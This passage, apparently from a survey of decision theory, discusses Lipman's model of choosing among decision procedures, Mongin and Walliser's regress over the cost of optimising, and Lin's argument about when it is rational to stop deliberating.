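In Lipman's model, the modeller builds these levels to describe the agent's options and uncertainty completely. The agent doesn't work through them, but picks the option that looks best to it before it does any computing. Lipman argues that this is the only reasonable assumption, because an agent that thought one option best and chose another would be acting on a whim. Economists can therefore assume without contradiction that an agent uses the best procedure, as long as "best" means best in the agent's own view.

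This answers Savage's worry about paradox, but it assumes a lot about the agent's first impressions, which have to cover every option in the complete set, including procedures from infinite levels. Lipman takes these impressions as given. He admits that a full theory would derive them from the facts of the problem, and that the way someone presents the problem would matter. A player with a list of 45,000 strategies would probably notice if the second was better than the first whatever anyone else did, but could easily miss this if the better strategy were in row 20,000.

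The theorem also doesn't guarantee a best option. Suppose stopping after n computations is worth 10 − 1/2ⁿ and never stopping is worth 0. However many computations the agent plans to do before stopping, planning one more would be better. The fixed point contains all these plans, but none of them is best.

In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999), Lipman showed how to derive an agent's states from its preferences under very weak conditions, so a modeller can infer what the agent considers possible from what it prefers. This helps describe the agent but doesn't determine how long the agent should think.

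### Mongin and Walliser's regress

Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser came to a different conclusion in 1988, when they asked whether an optimal choice remains optimal once the agent counts the cost of finding it. *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (Mongin 2000) gives a simple version in which a firm's best output depends on the wage, and the firm pays programmers the same wage to calculate that output. The level 1 calculation ignores the cost of the programmers, the level 2 calculation includes that cost but ignores its own, and so on. The regress converges if every level after some point gives the same decision.

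Mongin assumes that a rule costs more to run if it can lead to a larger number of different decisions. Suppose the best output is 100 units at a low wage and 60 at a high wage.

1. The level 1 rule is "make 100 if the wage is low and 60 if it is high".
2. At the low wage, the rule "always make 100" gives the same output with less programming, so level 2 chooses it. At the high wage, level 2 chooses "always make 60".
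3. Level 2 now has to choose between two rules according to the wage, which costs more than always choosing the same one. So at the low wage, level 3 chooses "always choose 'always make 100'", and it makes the matching choice at the high wage.
4. The same thing happens at every later level, so the regress never converges.

Mongin concludes that optimising can be irrational, because a sound principle should give the same answer when the agent applies it to its own use. But if all constant rules cost the same, the firm in this example makes 100 units at the low wage and 60 at the high wage at every level. Only the rule changes, because the wage check moves up one level each time, to where its cost has not yet been counted. Mongin mentions testing convergence by the final decisions instead, but finds this less plausible. With other costs, the output could also change between levels.

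One objection is that people reason through only a few levels. Mongin replies that an economist who says people optimise up to level n still has to explain what happens above it. If people don't optimise there, the theory is no longer a theory of optimisation, and if they optimise there unknowingly, the economist still has to include the costs of the higher levels.

Another objection is that every decision principle leads to a regress. Mongin answers that some of these regresses converge. A firm could optimise up to level n and always keep the result at higher levels, though he admits that this might be very inefficient.

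That admission shows that convergence proves little. Suppose an agent can either calculate or guess, and uses its current method to decide which method to use. If it would calculate that calculating is worthwhile, and would guess that guessing is good enough, it will keep whichever method it starts with. As with the copying procedure, either outcome is stable, but that doesn't show which method is better. If each method would lead the agent to choose the other, neither is stable, as with the contrary procedure.

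Lipman's and Mongin's results are compatible. In Lipman's model, the value of each procedure already includes its cost as the agent perceives it, and the agent chooses once from the complete set without computing anything. In Mongin's model, every level requires another calculation, which has its own cost. An agent that tried to calculate its best procedure level by level would still face Mongin's regress.

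People stop deliberating after finitely many steps, and Lin (2014) takes the real problem to be what makes it rational to stop. The cost of thinking provides part of an answer. In the example of the 500-digit number, thinking can add at most $50 to the agent's expected payoff, even if it reveals everything. If each step of thought costs at least $5, a plan that always takes more than ten steps is worse than acting at once. This rules out endless deliberation, but the agent still has to choose among the shorter plans, and comparing them carefully would use up part of the possible $50 gain.
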